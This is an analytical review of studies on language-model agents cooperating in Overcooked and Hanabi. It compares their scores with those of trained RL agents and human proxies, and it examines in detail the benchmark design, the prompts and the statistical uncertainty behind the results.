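*ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known language-model agent for Overcooked, designed to work with unfamiliar partners. Before each high-level action, the model analyses the scene, predicts what its partner intends to do and chooses an action. The scaffold later compares the prediction with what the partner did and, if they differ, either corrects the recorded prediction or marks it as wrong. A separate step checks whether the chosen action is possible and gives the model an explanation of any failure.

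The researchers tested ProAgent with five kinds of trained agent, including PBT and Fictitious Co-Play. The newest was COLE, which repeatedly looks for partners that its agents cooperate with badly and trains them to do better with those partners. When every agent played with all the others, ProAgent had the highest average score in eight of the ten combinations of kitchen and position. It also outscored the trained agents in four of the five kitchens when the partner was a human proxy.

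Some of this success may come from ProAgent's controller, the code that carries out its choices. When a partner blocks the way, the controller searches for another route. When the model has no clear goal, the controller moves the agent at random, which Zhang and colleagues say helps break deadlocks caused by the trained agents' conventions.

A later study by a different group, *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller advantage. It tested ProAgent again alongside the group's own agent, Co-π-tree. GPT-4o writes Co-π-tree as a program of if-then rules, with one set to predict the partner's next action and another to choose the agent's own. Over ten rounds, the program plays test games with one trained partner, and GPT-4o revises the rules that caused trouble. After that, the program plays without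 the language model.

The table shows the study's results averaged over both positions. The first column shows the result for the best of the five RL agents in each kitchen, so its results come from more than one agent.

| Layout | Best RL agent | ProAgent | Co-π-tree without partner prediction | Co-π-tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 173.1 | 169.7 | 166.9 | 181.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 170.7 | 242.5 | 250.7 | 256.9 |
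| Coordination Ring | 147.2 | 147.2 | 155.0 | 164.0 |
| Forced Coordination | 41.3 | 45.0 | 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 85.7 | 107.2 | 105.6 | 116.9 |

ProAgent was well ahead of the best RL agent in Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit, and about level with it elsewhere. GPT-4-turbo's self-play scores follow a similar pattern. One plausible reason is that dividing the work sensibly helps in these two kitchens, and a model can plan that in words. In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, much depends on not getting in each other's way, which gives an advantage to an agent that controls every step.

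Zhang and colleagues report that Co-π-tree improved the average reward by 35.4%, but the baseline average includes weak agents such as a behavioural clone. Across all five kitchens, Co-π-tree averaged 153.6, which is 29% more than the 119.2 averaged by COLE, the best single RL agent. Co-π-tree also had some practice on the task, since it was refined with a partner. The researchers never tested it with that partner, but the test partners came from the same small group of standard agents.

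### Planning by simulation

At the AAMAS conference in May 2026, Jing, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, presented an agent that uses a language model to simulate the game. It is called DTPAgent, and in the main tests it ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. It decides on each action as follows:

1. For each legal action a, the agent imagines taking it in the current state s.
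2. One copy of the model predicts the partner's action from examples of what this partner has done so far.
3. Another copy predicts the next state and reward.
4. The agent picks its own next action at random, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the simulated game ends.
5. After ten such simulations per action, the agent values the action by its best result and chooses the action with the highest value.

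In symbols, the value at time t is

Q(s, a) = maxₘ Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ rₘ,ₖ

where rₘ,ₖ is the predicted reward at timestep k of simulation m. Taking the maximum makes sense for the agent's own random actions, because it can choose the good ones when the time comes. But the maximum also favours simulations in which the partner happened to be helpful, and the agent can't choose that.

Over 50 games per setting, Jing and colleagues found that DTPAgent generally scored higher than five trained agents and three other language-model agents, including a version of ProAgent that used the same small model. With human proxies, it averaged 219 and 206 points from the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages, but only 98 and 132 in Coordination Ring. So a small model can do well in Overcooked if it has enough computation for each decision. With six legal actions and simulations only ten steps long, the method would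 need 6 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 1,200 predictions per choice.

The language models named in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger models are now available. The trained baselines are old too, and Forkel and colleagues' results suggest that a larger randomness bonus could have improved some of them. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a newer trained agent that predicts the next state of the kitchen. Researchers can infer what the agent expects its partner to do from the partner's position in that prediction, even though the agent doesn't use language.

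### How much theory of mind does Overcooked need?

Agashe and colleagues think Overcooked needs relatively little theory of mind. Both players see everything, and in most situations the model only has to work out the next useful step from the state of the kitchen. They contrast this with Hanabi, where the same models did far worse than trained agents.

The Co-π-tree results support this view. Without partner prediction, the program still averaged 145.1 points, compared with COLE's 119.2. Prediction added 8.5 points, less than half a soup per game, so about three-quarters of Co-π-tree's lead over COLE remained without it.

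Zhang and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect when they removed parts of ProAgent in Cramped Room. Without the guess about its partner's intention, the agent's score fell from 204 to 184, a loss of one soup. When it also skipped the analysis of the scene, its score fell to 100, a further loss of about four soups.

Partner prediction seems to matter more for DTPAgent. Its model predicted between 50% and 62% of partners' actions correctly, depending on the kitchen. When Jing and colleagues replaced these predictions with random ones, accuracy fell to about 17% and the scores with human proxies dropped considerably. But DTPAgent chooses actions by simulating both players, so random predictions spoil the whole simulation. They would do less harm to an agent that never simulates its partner.

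Even much larger models were poor at predicting a partner's next move. *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu et al., 2025) tested 15 models on this task using images of the game. OpenAI's o3 was right 40.5% of the time, and no other model exceeded 27%. Guessing would have given 16.7%. Some errors may have come from misreading the images, since o3 correctly identified only about 70% of their basic elements.

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed that reasoning about the partner is decisive in some Overcooked situations. They made the Cramped Room layout fully symmetrical and gave each pair of agents, based on Llama-3.3-70B, up to 100 timesteps to finish the task. A zero-order agent chooses without predicting what its partner will do. A first-order agent assumes that its partner is zero-order, and a second-order agent assumes that its partner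 is first-order.

| Pair | Average timesteps (100 = failure) |
|---|---|
| Zero-order with zero-order | 100.0 |
| First-order with first-order | 96.4 |
| Second-order with second-order | 83.5 |
| Zero-order with first-order | 44.0 |
| First-order with second-order | 50.0 |

When two zero-order agents approach the pot, both try to step into the same space. Two first-order agents both wait, because each expects the other to go ahead. A mixed pair succeeds because one agent goes and the other gives way. Giving both agents more theory of mind therefore hardly helps if they still reason in the same way. They need to differ somehow, and a bit of randomness can also provide that difference, as it does in ProAgent's controller.

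Mu and colleagues then built an agent that adapts to its partner. It predicts the partner's move at all three levels and relies on the level that has been most accurate. With a mix of partners, two versions of this agent averaged 48.1 and 49.2 timesteps, compared with 49.1 for an agent trained with PBT and between 56 and 65 for language-model agents with a fixed level. The adaptive agent mostly classified the PBT agent as zero-order, and the researchers conclude that the PBT agent shows no genuine theory of mind from the adaptive agent's perspective.

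This classification is weak evidence about how the PBT agent works, because the adaptive agent could choose from only three categories, and none of them was a learned habit of giving way. But the PBT agent's time shows that a trained agent can coordinate as well here as one that explicitly works out how its partner thinks.

### CoordinationQA

Agashe and colleagues designed CoordinationQA, their test on paused games, to show which skills a model lacks. It has 66 situations, 25 of them from Overcooked, 28 from Hanabi and 13 from two chase games that the researchers designed. They picked difficult situations and removed any without a clear best answer. Each situation comes with three multiple-choice questions, for a total of 198:

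- An environment question is about the facts, such as how many more onions a cooker needs.
- A theory-of-mind question usually asks what the partner will do next. In Hanabi, it asks what the partner needs to know or meant by its last move.
- A joint-planning question asks for the best next action.

GPT-4-turbo answered more than 80% of the environment questions correctly. Models generally did worse on theory of mind, although GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o still did well. On joint planning, even the best model got less than 40% right, and some open models did worse than random guessing.

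This last result seems to conflict with the game scores, because an agent has to answer a joint-planning question every time it acts. But the questions concern unusually hard moments and cover all four games. An Overcooked team can also make many second-best choices and still deliver soup, only a little later.

The researchers then correlated the models' test results with their Overcooked scores. The correlation was 0.88 for environment questions, 0.66 for theory of mind and 0.85 for joint planning. They take this as further evidence that Overcooked depends more on understanding the kitchen than on understanding the partner. But the correlations are based on only four models. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53 to above 0.99 for environment questions and from −0.82 to 0.99 for theory of mind, so the difference between these two correlations is almost no evidence for that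 conclusion.

### Speed and real partners

Agashe and colleagues say that their language-model agents were too slow for real-time use. This matters with human partners, who keep moving while the model generates a response, whereas a simulation can pause. The researchers also left out a separate theory-of-mind step in Overcooked because it would have taken too much time and money for little benefit.

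*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of response delay in a harder version of Overcooked, where a timestep lasts a quarter of a second, beef can burn and missed orders cost points. The models first played alone. Small models responded quickly but achieved little, and some capable models were so slow that they finished with negative scores. Every model did worse than a simple hand-written program.

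The researchers' own agent, DPT-Agent, combines a hand-written program that keeps acting with a language model that studies the human partner in the background and adjusts the program's rules. They tested it with students, using GPT-4o-mini, and had 68 valid sets of results. The agent and its human partner averaged 111.5 points on one map and 160.6 on the other with the agent's theory-of-mind module, compared with 103.2 and 152.0 without it. Zhang and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the differences are only slightly larger than the standard errors of the averages, which range from 5 to 8 points. On the second map, the students preferred the version without the module.

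Co-π-tree avoids the delay because its finished program doesn't call a language model. Zhang and colleagues had 20 volunteers play with three versions of it. The full version had the highest average score in all five kitchens and the version without partner prediction had the lowest, so partner prediction may be more useful with people than with trained agents. They left out ProAgent because it was too slow to play with people in real time.

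Neither study had people play with an RL agent. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), another test of language models, had ten volunteers play in pairs with each other as a human baseline. So the evidence that language models make better partners for people than trained agents do comes from games with human proxies.

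## How well do language models play Hanabi with copies of themselves?

By 2024, language models played Overcooked about as well as trained agents but were far behind them in Hanabi. Agashe and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo play Hanabi with a copy of itself, and it averaged 13.3 points out of 25. The trained agents in their comparison (the Bayesian Action Decoder, the Simplified Action Decoder and Off-Belief Learning) average about 24.

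GPT-4-turbo also had help from its scaffold, which made it reason about its partner before each move and then check the chosen move for fatal mistakes. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4-turbo a single prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and it averaged 5.2 points in two-player games. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but the eight-point gap suggests that the scaffold accounted for much of the higher score. The best of the nine models in *SPIN-Bench* was OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers). It averaged 16.4 points with two players and 14.2 with five.

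### Watson, Sherlock and Mycroft

Ramesh and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far. They had 17 language models from 2024 and 2025 play in teams of two to five, with a separate copy of the same model in every seat and nobody coordinating them. Each model played ten games per team size, and all the models played with the same ten shuffles of the deck. An earlier version of the study, *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?*, appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

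The researchers wrote three prompts, named after Sherlock Holmes characters, that differ mainly in how much the software works out for the model.

Watson is the minimal prompt. It describes the current position, including what each player has learned directly from hints, and includes a notice when the final round has begun. It also gives a short list of priorities: play a card known to be safe, otherwise give a useful hint, otherwise discard the safest card.

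Sherlock adds deductions from the game engine, the program that runs the game. Suppose a player holds a yellow 2 and a red 5, and a partner hints "red". Watson shows everyone that the second card is red. Sherlock also shows that the first card is not red and lists the colours and ranks it could still have. The lists reflect only hints, so the model has to rule out for itself the cards that it can see elsewhere or that players have discarded. Sherlock also includes general advice on Hanabi strategy and an instruction to calculate probabilities before choosing a move.

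With Mycroft, the model has to keep its own record. The engine gives a player information about its own cards only when a hint has pointed to them directly, and it no longer reports what the partners know. On each turn, the model writes down its estimate of what every other player knows, rates the possible moves and explains its choice. It gets these notes back on its next turn and has to update them, including the positions of cards that shift after someone plays or discards one.

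### Scores with the first two prompts

With Watson, the reasoning models generally averaged more than 13 points and the other models less than 10. Sherlock widened this gap, raising the averages of the reasoning models Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 2.7 points, though o4-mini gained only 0.6. Among the non-reasoning models, only Mistral Medium 3 improved. Average scores fell by 3.9 points for Grok-3, 4.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 2.4 for the GPT-4.1 models.

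Ramesh and colleagues found that the weaker models could follow a simple instruction such as "always play the safe move", but often became confused when they also had to calculate probabilities. A model's score with Sherlock therefore partly measures whether it can handle a long, demanding prompt.

With Sherlock, the best average scores ranged from about 15 to 18 points, depending on the number of players. Averaged over all team sizes, o3 and Grok-3-mini both scored about 17.

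To see which parts of the prompt mattered, the researchers had Grok-3-mini play one five-player shuffle ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 12.2 with Watson and 14.5 with the prompt from *SPIN-Bench*, which also lists the possible identities of each card. The lists alone apparently didn't help, because the average rose slightly, to 15.4, when the researchers deleted them. The model averaged 16.1 with Sherlock, which includes the lists and tells it to use them in its calculations.

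These differences are small for ten games, and all the games used the same shuffle. The team lost one Watson game early with 3 points. Without that game, the Watson average would have been 13.2 instead of 12.2. One early loss can therefore move a ten-game average by a point, which is more than the difference between many of the models near the top.

### Scores when models keep their own record

The researchers tested the stronger reasoning models with Mycroft. The table shows results for four of them, averaged over all team sizes.

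| Model | Average with Mycroft | Compared with Sherlock | Compared with Watson |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15.7 | −1.2 | about +0.3 |
| Grok-3-mini | 14.9 | −2.1 | about +0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.3 | −3.7 | about −1.0 |
| o4-mini | 11.3 | −3.7 | about −3.1 |

All four did worse than with Sherlock. Watson provides no deductions or notes from earlier turns, but it does show each player what the partners have learned from hints. The notes o4-mini wrote were a poor substitute for that information, but those of o3 and Grok-3-mini were good enough to make up for losing it.

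Ramesh and colleagues checked the notes that Grok-3-mini and o4-mini kept in five-player games against the engine's record. Another copy of o4-mini judged the notes on a scale where 1 is perfect. Grok-3-mini's notes scored 0.46 overall and o4-mini's scored 0.25, so any bias the judge had towards its own model was too small to change the order. Grok-3-mini also had the better game score, as one would expect, but two models are too few to show how closely record-keeping and playing ability are related.

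Most models also did worse with Mycroft in two-player games than with three or four players. This is surprising, since a player with one partner has less to keep track of. The researchers' explanation is that tracking errors do more harm in two-player games.

### Trained agents, search and people

The next table compares the best language model at each team size, using Sherlock, with two kinds of trained agent. R3D2 reads the game as text and uses a single network to play with any number of partners. Its scores are approximate and come from Ramesh and colleagues. The independent PPO scores are those Forkel and colleagues reported for agents trained with a small randomness bonus, separately for each team size.

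| Players | Best language model | R3D2 | Independent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.6 (o3) | at least 20 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 (Grok-3-mini) | at least 20 | 24.8 |
| 4 | 17.4 (Grok-3-mini) | at least 20 | 24.6 |
| 5 | 15.7 (o3) | about 18 | 24.1 |

The best language models were about seven points behind PPO with two to four players and more than eight points behind with five. If anything, the scoring rule makes the language models look better than they are, since a losing team kept its points. Hu and colleagues' best Off-Belief Learning agents averaged about 24 with two players, even though a losing team got zero. Ramesh and colleagues quote the R3D2 scores without saying which scoring rule was used. The rule can make little difference for agents that average more than 24, because they can't have lost many games early.

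In self-play, the PPO agents lost less than half a point between two and five players, while o3 lost about two points. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that language models may have more general cooperative skills, because their models' scores fell less as teams grew than those of trained agents, which dropped from over 20 with two players to about 15 with five. But those figures for trained agents come from cross-play, while the language models played with copies of themselves. The language models' advantage here is that the same model can play at every team size with no training on the game.

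Reinforcement-learning agents also need many practice games to play well. Ramesh and colleagues trained MAPPO agents on 64,000 games for each team size, and even in their best stretches these agents averaged only 6.2 to 8.8 points. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) reports that an early RL agent from Bard and colleagues, trained for far longer, averages about 18.2 in self-play. That is only about a point more than o3 or Grok-3-mini with Sherlock, though the RL agent was scored under the stricter rule.

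An agent can do better still if it searches before it moves. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) reports that the best self-play results at the time came from applying a search method called SPARTA to the Simplified Action Decoder. SPARTA starts from a complete strategy, which may be trained. Before a move, it considers hands the player might be holding, simulates how the game would continue after each possible move, and departs from the strategy if another move looks better. Ramesh and colleagues put the scores of such agents above 23, again without naming the scoring rule.

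For three or more players, though, *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* gives the self-play record as of 2022 to a hand-written program called WTFWThat. It uses a code based on puzzles in which people have to guess the colour of their own hat. With five players, a simple version of the code works like this:

1. All players use the same rule to turn any hand they can see into a number from 0 to 7. Each number is an instruction, such as "play your first card" or "discard your third card".
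2. A player can give eight kinds of hint, since there are four partners and each can receive a colour or a rank. Each kind of hint also stands for a number from 0 to 7.
3. Suppose the partners' hands have the numbers 3, 5, 1 and 6. The sum is 15, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8, so the player gives the hint that stands for 7.
4. The partner whose number is 3 can see the other three hands, which add up to 12. Only 3 brings the total to a number that leaves a remainder of 7, so this partner now knows its own instruction. The others do the same calculation.

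Four players can therefore each work out what to do from one hint, and as with any fixed convention, they don't need to infer what the hinter was thinking. High self-play scores like these are a benchmark for how much information a team can pass through a hint, but they are a poor measure of theory of mind.

To compare language models with people, Ramesh and colleagues collected the scores of 80,699 games from BoardGameGeek, a website where players can log their results. Roughly three-quarters of these games had higher scores than the best language models achieved. The models were further below the human median in games with few players. The researchers estimate that experienced players score about 18 to 23 points.

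Yao and colleagues had compared their models with 54,977 games from the same website and found that none reached the lower quartile, so the newer models had caught up somewhat. Neither comparison is exact, because people log their own games on the site. They may be more likely to record good results than bad ones, and some may keep their points after losing the third life while others record zero.

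These results show how well language models played Hanabi in 2025. Nobody appears to have published scores for the current models, released in the second half of 2026.

### Two very different scores for DeepSeek-R1

In *SPIN-Bench*, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6.0 points with two players. Ramesh and colleagues got 14.2 from the same model with their minimal prompt. They see the difference as a sign that unstable test methods can make models look worse than they are.

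The scoring rule probably isn't the reason, since Ramesh and colleagues say they followed *SPIN-Bench* in letting losing teams keep their points. The prompt is also an unlikely explanation, because Grok-3-mini did better with the *SPIN-Bench* prompt than with Watson in the test described above, although that test used a different model and five players. GPT-4o averaged about 5 points in both studies, so the *SPIN-Bench* setup did not lower every model's score.

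A small number of games seems a more likely cause. Yao and colleagues don't state how many they ran, but the SPIN-Bench website lists 44 Hanabi averages for 11 models, and 43 of them are multiples of 0.2, as expected if each averages five whole-number scores. The exception is DeepSeek-R1's 11.3 with four players. Five games can't produce that average, but three games totaling 34 points can, so the model may have played even fewer games than the others. Its averages also vary widely, from 6.0 with two players to 16.0 with three. Differences in skill are unlikely to explain that variation, but it is normal for a handful of games that include an early loss or two.

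Invalid outputs may also have lowered DeepSeek-R1's score. Ramesh and colleagues report that DeepSeek models sometimes answered in the wrong format, and they recommend code that re-prompts the model until it returns a valid move. *SPIN-Bench* allowed ten retries after an illegal move and then counted the game as lost. If some of DeepSeek-R1's games ended this way, its score would partly reflect formatting errors, but nobody has rerun the original test to check.

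The same model averaged about 7.5 points in Liang and colleagues' five-player games, compared with 13.0 in *SPIN-Bench*. A language model's Hanabi score therefore means little unless the reader knows the prompt, the number of games and how invalid moves were handled.

### Why do language models fall short?

A team can lose points in Hanabi because its players misread each other's intentions, lose track of who knows what, plan badly or take too many risks with the team's lives. Hayler and colleagues argue that it is difficult to pinpoint why coordination fails in complex games like Hanabi, but Ramesh and colleagues' experiments isolate one of these causes fairly well and give hints about the others.

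That cause is state tracking. The four models in the table scored between 1.2 and 3.7 points lower in Mycroft, where they had to track the state themselves, than in Sherlock, though Mycroft also requires them to write more on every turn. But even when the engine tracked the state, the best models averaged only about 17 points, so most of the gap of seven or eight points between them and the trained agents must have another cause.

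Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the models can't consistently infer their teammates' intentions and often fail to anticipate what other players will do. The scores alone can't establish this. Level-1 Off-Belief Learning agents, which read hints literally, average 20.92 points in two-player games under the stricter scoring rule, more than three points better than o3. So even if language models never inferred more from a hint than its literal meaning, this would explain only part of their shortfall in two-player games.

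One experiment addressed intentions more directly by splitting the work among several copies of Grok-3-mini. One copy read the history of moves and speculated about what the partners meant, and a final copy picked the move. In two-player games with the history reader, one team scored 23 points but a few others scored below 10, and the researchers removed the history reader from the two-player setup. Guesses about intentions can apparently help a great deal when they are right and ruin a game when they are wrong. However, the final copy also received advice from other specialized copies, which could have affected the scores too.

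A cleaner test would be to tell the model what its partner meant by each hint, as Yin and colleagues gave models the correct beliefs in household tasks. If scores then rose to the level of the trained agents, misread intentions would be the main problem. The researchers released their game logs, so one could also calculate Fukushima and colleagues' convention gap for language models to see how much their partners' choices convey beyond the literal hints.

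Planning errors are easier to see in the transcripts, and some are basic. One model played a green 5 when the green stack had only reached 2 and wrote that this would add three points, although the prompt included the rule that stacks must grow one card at a time. Other models rated one move highest and then chose a different one. These mistakes were more common among models without reasoning training, and nobody has measured how many points the best models lose to them.

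Occasional lapses don't seem to be the main problem for a strong model with a good prompt. When Grok-3-mini produced five candidate moves per turn and chose the best one, its average score rose by about 1.5 points with the Watson prompt in games with more than two players. With the Sherlock prompt, it rose by only 0.1. The five candidates were usually nearly identical, so any mistake would usually appear in all of them.

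Models also handled their lives differently. Llama 4 Maverick often played cards it knew too little about, and its games lasted only about 20 to 25 turns, compared with more than 60 for most models. Gemini 2.5 Pro played aggressively until it had one life left and then became careful, sometimes too late. Grok-3-mini rarely lost lives, so its scores varied much less. But caution alone isn't enough to do well. With the minimal prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash survived about three times as long as Llama 4 Maverick but scored lower because it wasted turns on redundant hints and unnecessary discards.

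None of the experiments varied only the penalty for losing a life, although the scoring rule greatly affects how much risk is sensible. Suppose a team has 16 points and one life, and the player taking the last turn is considering a card that will fit with probability p. If a losing team keeps its points, the player should take any chance of scoring, because a failed play leaves the score at 16. If a losing team gets zero, playing the card is worth 17p points on average and doing something else is worth 16, so the player should play it only if p is above 16/17, or about 94%.

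Ramesh and colleagues announce the final round in their prompts, partly to encourage the last player to take risks, which suits the scoring rule they used. Changing the score of every lost game to zero therefore wouldn't show how the models would have done under the printed rule. A model told that it could lose everything might have played more carefully.

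## Who plays Hanabi better with unfamiliar partners?

In 2025, the best language models were still seven or eight points behind trained agents when each played Hanabi with copies of itself. But a trained agent's easiest partners are its copies, because they share every convention it learned. Agashe and colleagues argue that language models have the advantage with unfamiliar partners, writing that these agents, "unlike RL methods, exhibit robustness to unseen partners".

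The Hanabi experiment compares GPT-4-turbo with the Simplified Action Decoder, which learns through self-play. Each agent played with a copy of itself and with two Off-Belief Learning agents. The level-1 partner reads hints literally, while the level-4 partner infers more from them. The score is the number of cards the team placed, averaged over three games.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | With Off-Belief Learning, level 4 |
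|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.7 | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 13.7 | 15.0 | 12.0 |

GPT-4-turbo's average score of 15.0 has a reported standard error of 2.9. With only three games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points to the maximum of 25, so the rise from 13.7 is no evidence that the model did better with a new partner. The trained agent's drop is much more certain, because its scores in three games with the level-4 partner were very similar, and such agents had also done very badly with partners from other training runs in Hu and colleagues' tests.

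The Simplified Action Decoder prepares an agent to play only with copies of itself, so this drop doesn't show that RL methods in general fail with new partners. Methods meant for unfamiliar partners already existed, and Agashe and colleagues used agents trained with one of them as partners. GPT-4-turbo scored 12 and 15 points, no better than the 14 to 22 that level-4 Off-Belief Learning agents had averaged with Other-Play agents.

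The change in score from self-play to cross-play is also a poor measure of how good a partner an agent is. GPT-4-turbo started ten points lower, so its score had less room to fall. Its new partners were much stronger players than its copy, which could raise the team's score even if GPT-4-turbo played as before. It was given the same prompt in both tests, and the researchers didn't check whether it interpreted hints differently after seeing its partner play. The results therefore suggest that GPT-4-turbo didn't depend on conventions shared only with its copy, but they don't suggest that it adapted to its new partners.

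### Mixed teams of language models

Ramesh and colleagues tested teams of one copy of Grok-3-mini and one to four copies of o4-mini, using the Mycroft prompt, in which each player keeps its own notes. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. They report a gain of about 1.7 points over o4-mini alone even when Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns.

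They call this preliminary evidence that language models differ from traditional RL agents, which do much worse in cross-play than in self-play. They also mention adding stronger players one after another in their conclusion, but no team in the experiment they describe had more than one Grok-3-mini.

A score between those of the two models is expected if neither relies on private conventions, because the team's result then depends mostly on its members' skill. Some trained agents don't rely on private conventions either. Level-1 Off-Belief Learning agents average 20.9 points whether they play with copies or with agents from other runs. The two language models also used the same scaffold, whereas independent developers might use different ones. Language models in mixed teams can still misunderstand each other. In a smaller version of Hanabi, Hayler and colleagues attribute most failures to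 mismatched assumptions about conventions.

### How the human proxies work

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (2025) is a much larger test with partners that imitate people. Dizdarević and colleagues built its human proxies in three steps:

1. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. The players follow the H-Group conventions, a published collection of strategies that people combine in different ways depending on their skill.
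2. They trained networks on these games by behavioural cloning. These clones often failed in positions that were missing from the data. With copies of themselves, the two-player clones lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%.
3. They improved the clones through self-play with independent PPO, adding a penalty for departing from the clone's behaviour.

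The loss in the third step is

L = (1 − λ) L_PPO + λ D(π_clone ‖ π_proxy)

L_PPO is the usual reinforcement-learning loss. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the clone and the proxy give every move the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3 for the four finished proxies, two for each team size. In self-play, the proxies average just under 23 points with two players and about 21 with three, and they lose all their lives in fewer than four games in a thousand.

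The penalty preserves the human conventions. One three-player clone averaged 7.2 points with copies of itself but 18.9 with two proxies, so it had apparently still learned the conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent from the same clone without the penalty, and it averaged 4.0 with copies of itself and only 6.9 with two proxies.

The researchers keep the proxies on a server to stop developers from tuning their agents to them. A registered team gets one run of 1,000 games for each number of players, and its agent receives only the information a player in its seat would have. The researchers also released 3,079 human games for training.

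### How human-like are the proxies?

The researchers tested the proxies on human games held out of training. With two players, a proxy's top-ranked move matched the human's move 63% of the time, and its top four included the human's move 95% of the time. There are only 20 possible moves, and several may be reasonable at once. The original clones matched people slightly more often, by three and eight percentage points. The three-player proxies' top-ranked move matched the human's about 44% of the time.

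The proxies also play in a similar style to people. Two-player proxies gave hints on 45% and 48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% for people, and they knew about as much as people did about the cards they played. The researchers went through one game move by move and judged that the proxies followed the H-Group conventions 88% of the time. They found many of the mistakes human-like. For example, one proxy seemed to use a rule for protecting 2s from being discarded when the rule didn't apply.

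These checks show that the proxies play like a particular group of experienced players, whereas casual players may not know the conventions at all. The proxies may also be more reliable than the people they imitate, because the training games apparently include no losses. The lowest score among the 101,096 two-player games is 1, and a team that loses all its lives scores 0. People on the site sometimes lose. In the 425 games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, human pairs averaged 18.5 points when losses counted as zero and 20.3 when losing teams kept the points they had scored.

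The proxies can respond to what has happened in a game, but they don't learn from one game to the next as a person might. Dizdarević and colleagues left tests with real people to future work.

### Results with the proxies

The challenge uses strict scoring. The researchers tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 with two prompts, one of which explained basic H-Group conventions. The table shows each agent's mean score, with the median in brackets.

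| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 (22) | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-Play | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Clone improved through self-play | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Independent PPO | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
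| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| Clone only | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| Human proxies, for comparison | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |

The "clone improved through self-play" used the same method as the proxies but learned only from released games. Off-Belief Learning used no human data and came first in the two-player games. It has no three-player result because the researchers didn't have a trained three-player version.

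DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each setting because of time and cost, while the other agents played 1,000. Its scores vary so much from game to game that the standard error of each average is probably about 1 point, compared with about 0.3 for the other agents. Chance could easily explain DeepSeek-R1's lead of 0.59 points over the improved clone in three-player games, but not its deficit of about 11 points against Off-Belief Learning in two-player games.

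The challenge's optional second part measures how much probability an agent assigns to the moves people made in other games. The plain clone did best at this among the agents that had only the released data, although it was the worst partner in the table. The best response to a clone was one of the worst at this task but the second-best partner in two-player games. So an agent doesn't have to play like a person to play well with a proxy. The researchers didn't test DeepSeek-R1 on this part.

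### A mean of 9.91 and a median of 0

With two players and the written conventions, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9.91 points over 100 games, but its median score was 0. The team therefore scored nothing in at least 51 games, almost certainly because it lost its third life. The other games, 49 at most, supplied all 991 points, an average of at least 20 each. Since the maximum score is 25, the team must have scored points in at least 40 games. So it scored nothing in 51 to 60 games and usually did well in the rest.

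Lenient scoring would have given the team some points for the lost games, but the paper doesn't report how many. In another set of games, which paired people with three rule-based programs, Fukushima and colleagues found an average score of 7.2 under strict scoring and 12.1 under lenient scoring. Pairs of programs averaged 10.7 and 11.7. The human-AI teams therefore did clearly worse than the pairs of programs under strict scoring, but about as well under lenient scoring.

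This also makes it hard to tell how much an unfamiliar partner lowered DeepSeek-R1's score. It averaged 14.2 points with a copy of itself, but those games used Ramesh and colleagues' minimal prompt and lenient scoring. A fair comparison would need self-play games with the challenge's prompt and scoring rule.

### Why did DeepSeek-R1 lose so many games?

One likely reason is that the proxies treat many hints as instructions. In the version of the conventions given to DeepSeek-R1, a player's rightmost unhinted card is the next one to discard. A hint that includes that card can mean "keep this" or "play this". A hint that includes only other previously unhinted cards normally means "play the leftmost of these".

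Suppose DeepSeek-R1 tells its partner which cards are 3s, simply because that seems useful to know. A partner who follows the conventions may play one of them, and if the card doesn't fit, the team loses a life. Losing three lives this way ends the game with a score of zero.

In games between people and programs, cards that people played right after a hint failed 30.8% of the time with the program that simply gave informative hints, compared with 7.6% and 8.3% with the two that hinted at a particular action. Under strict scoring, teams with the first program averaged only 2.9 points. Dizdarević and colleagues don't report whether DeepSeek-R1's games went wrong in this way, but adding the conventions to the prompt raised its two-player score by 4.5 points.

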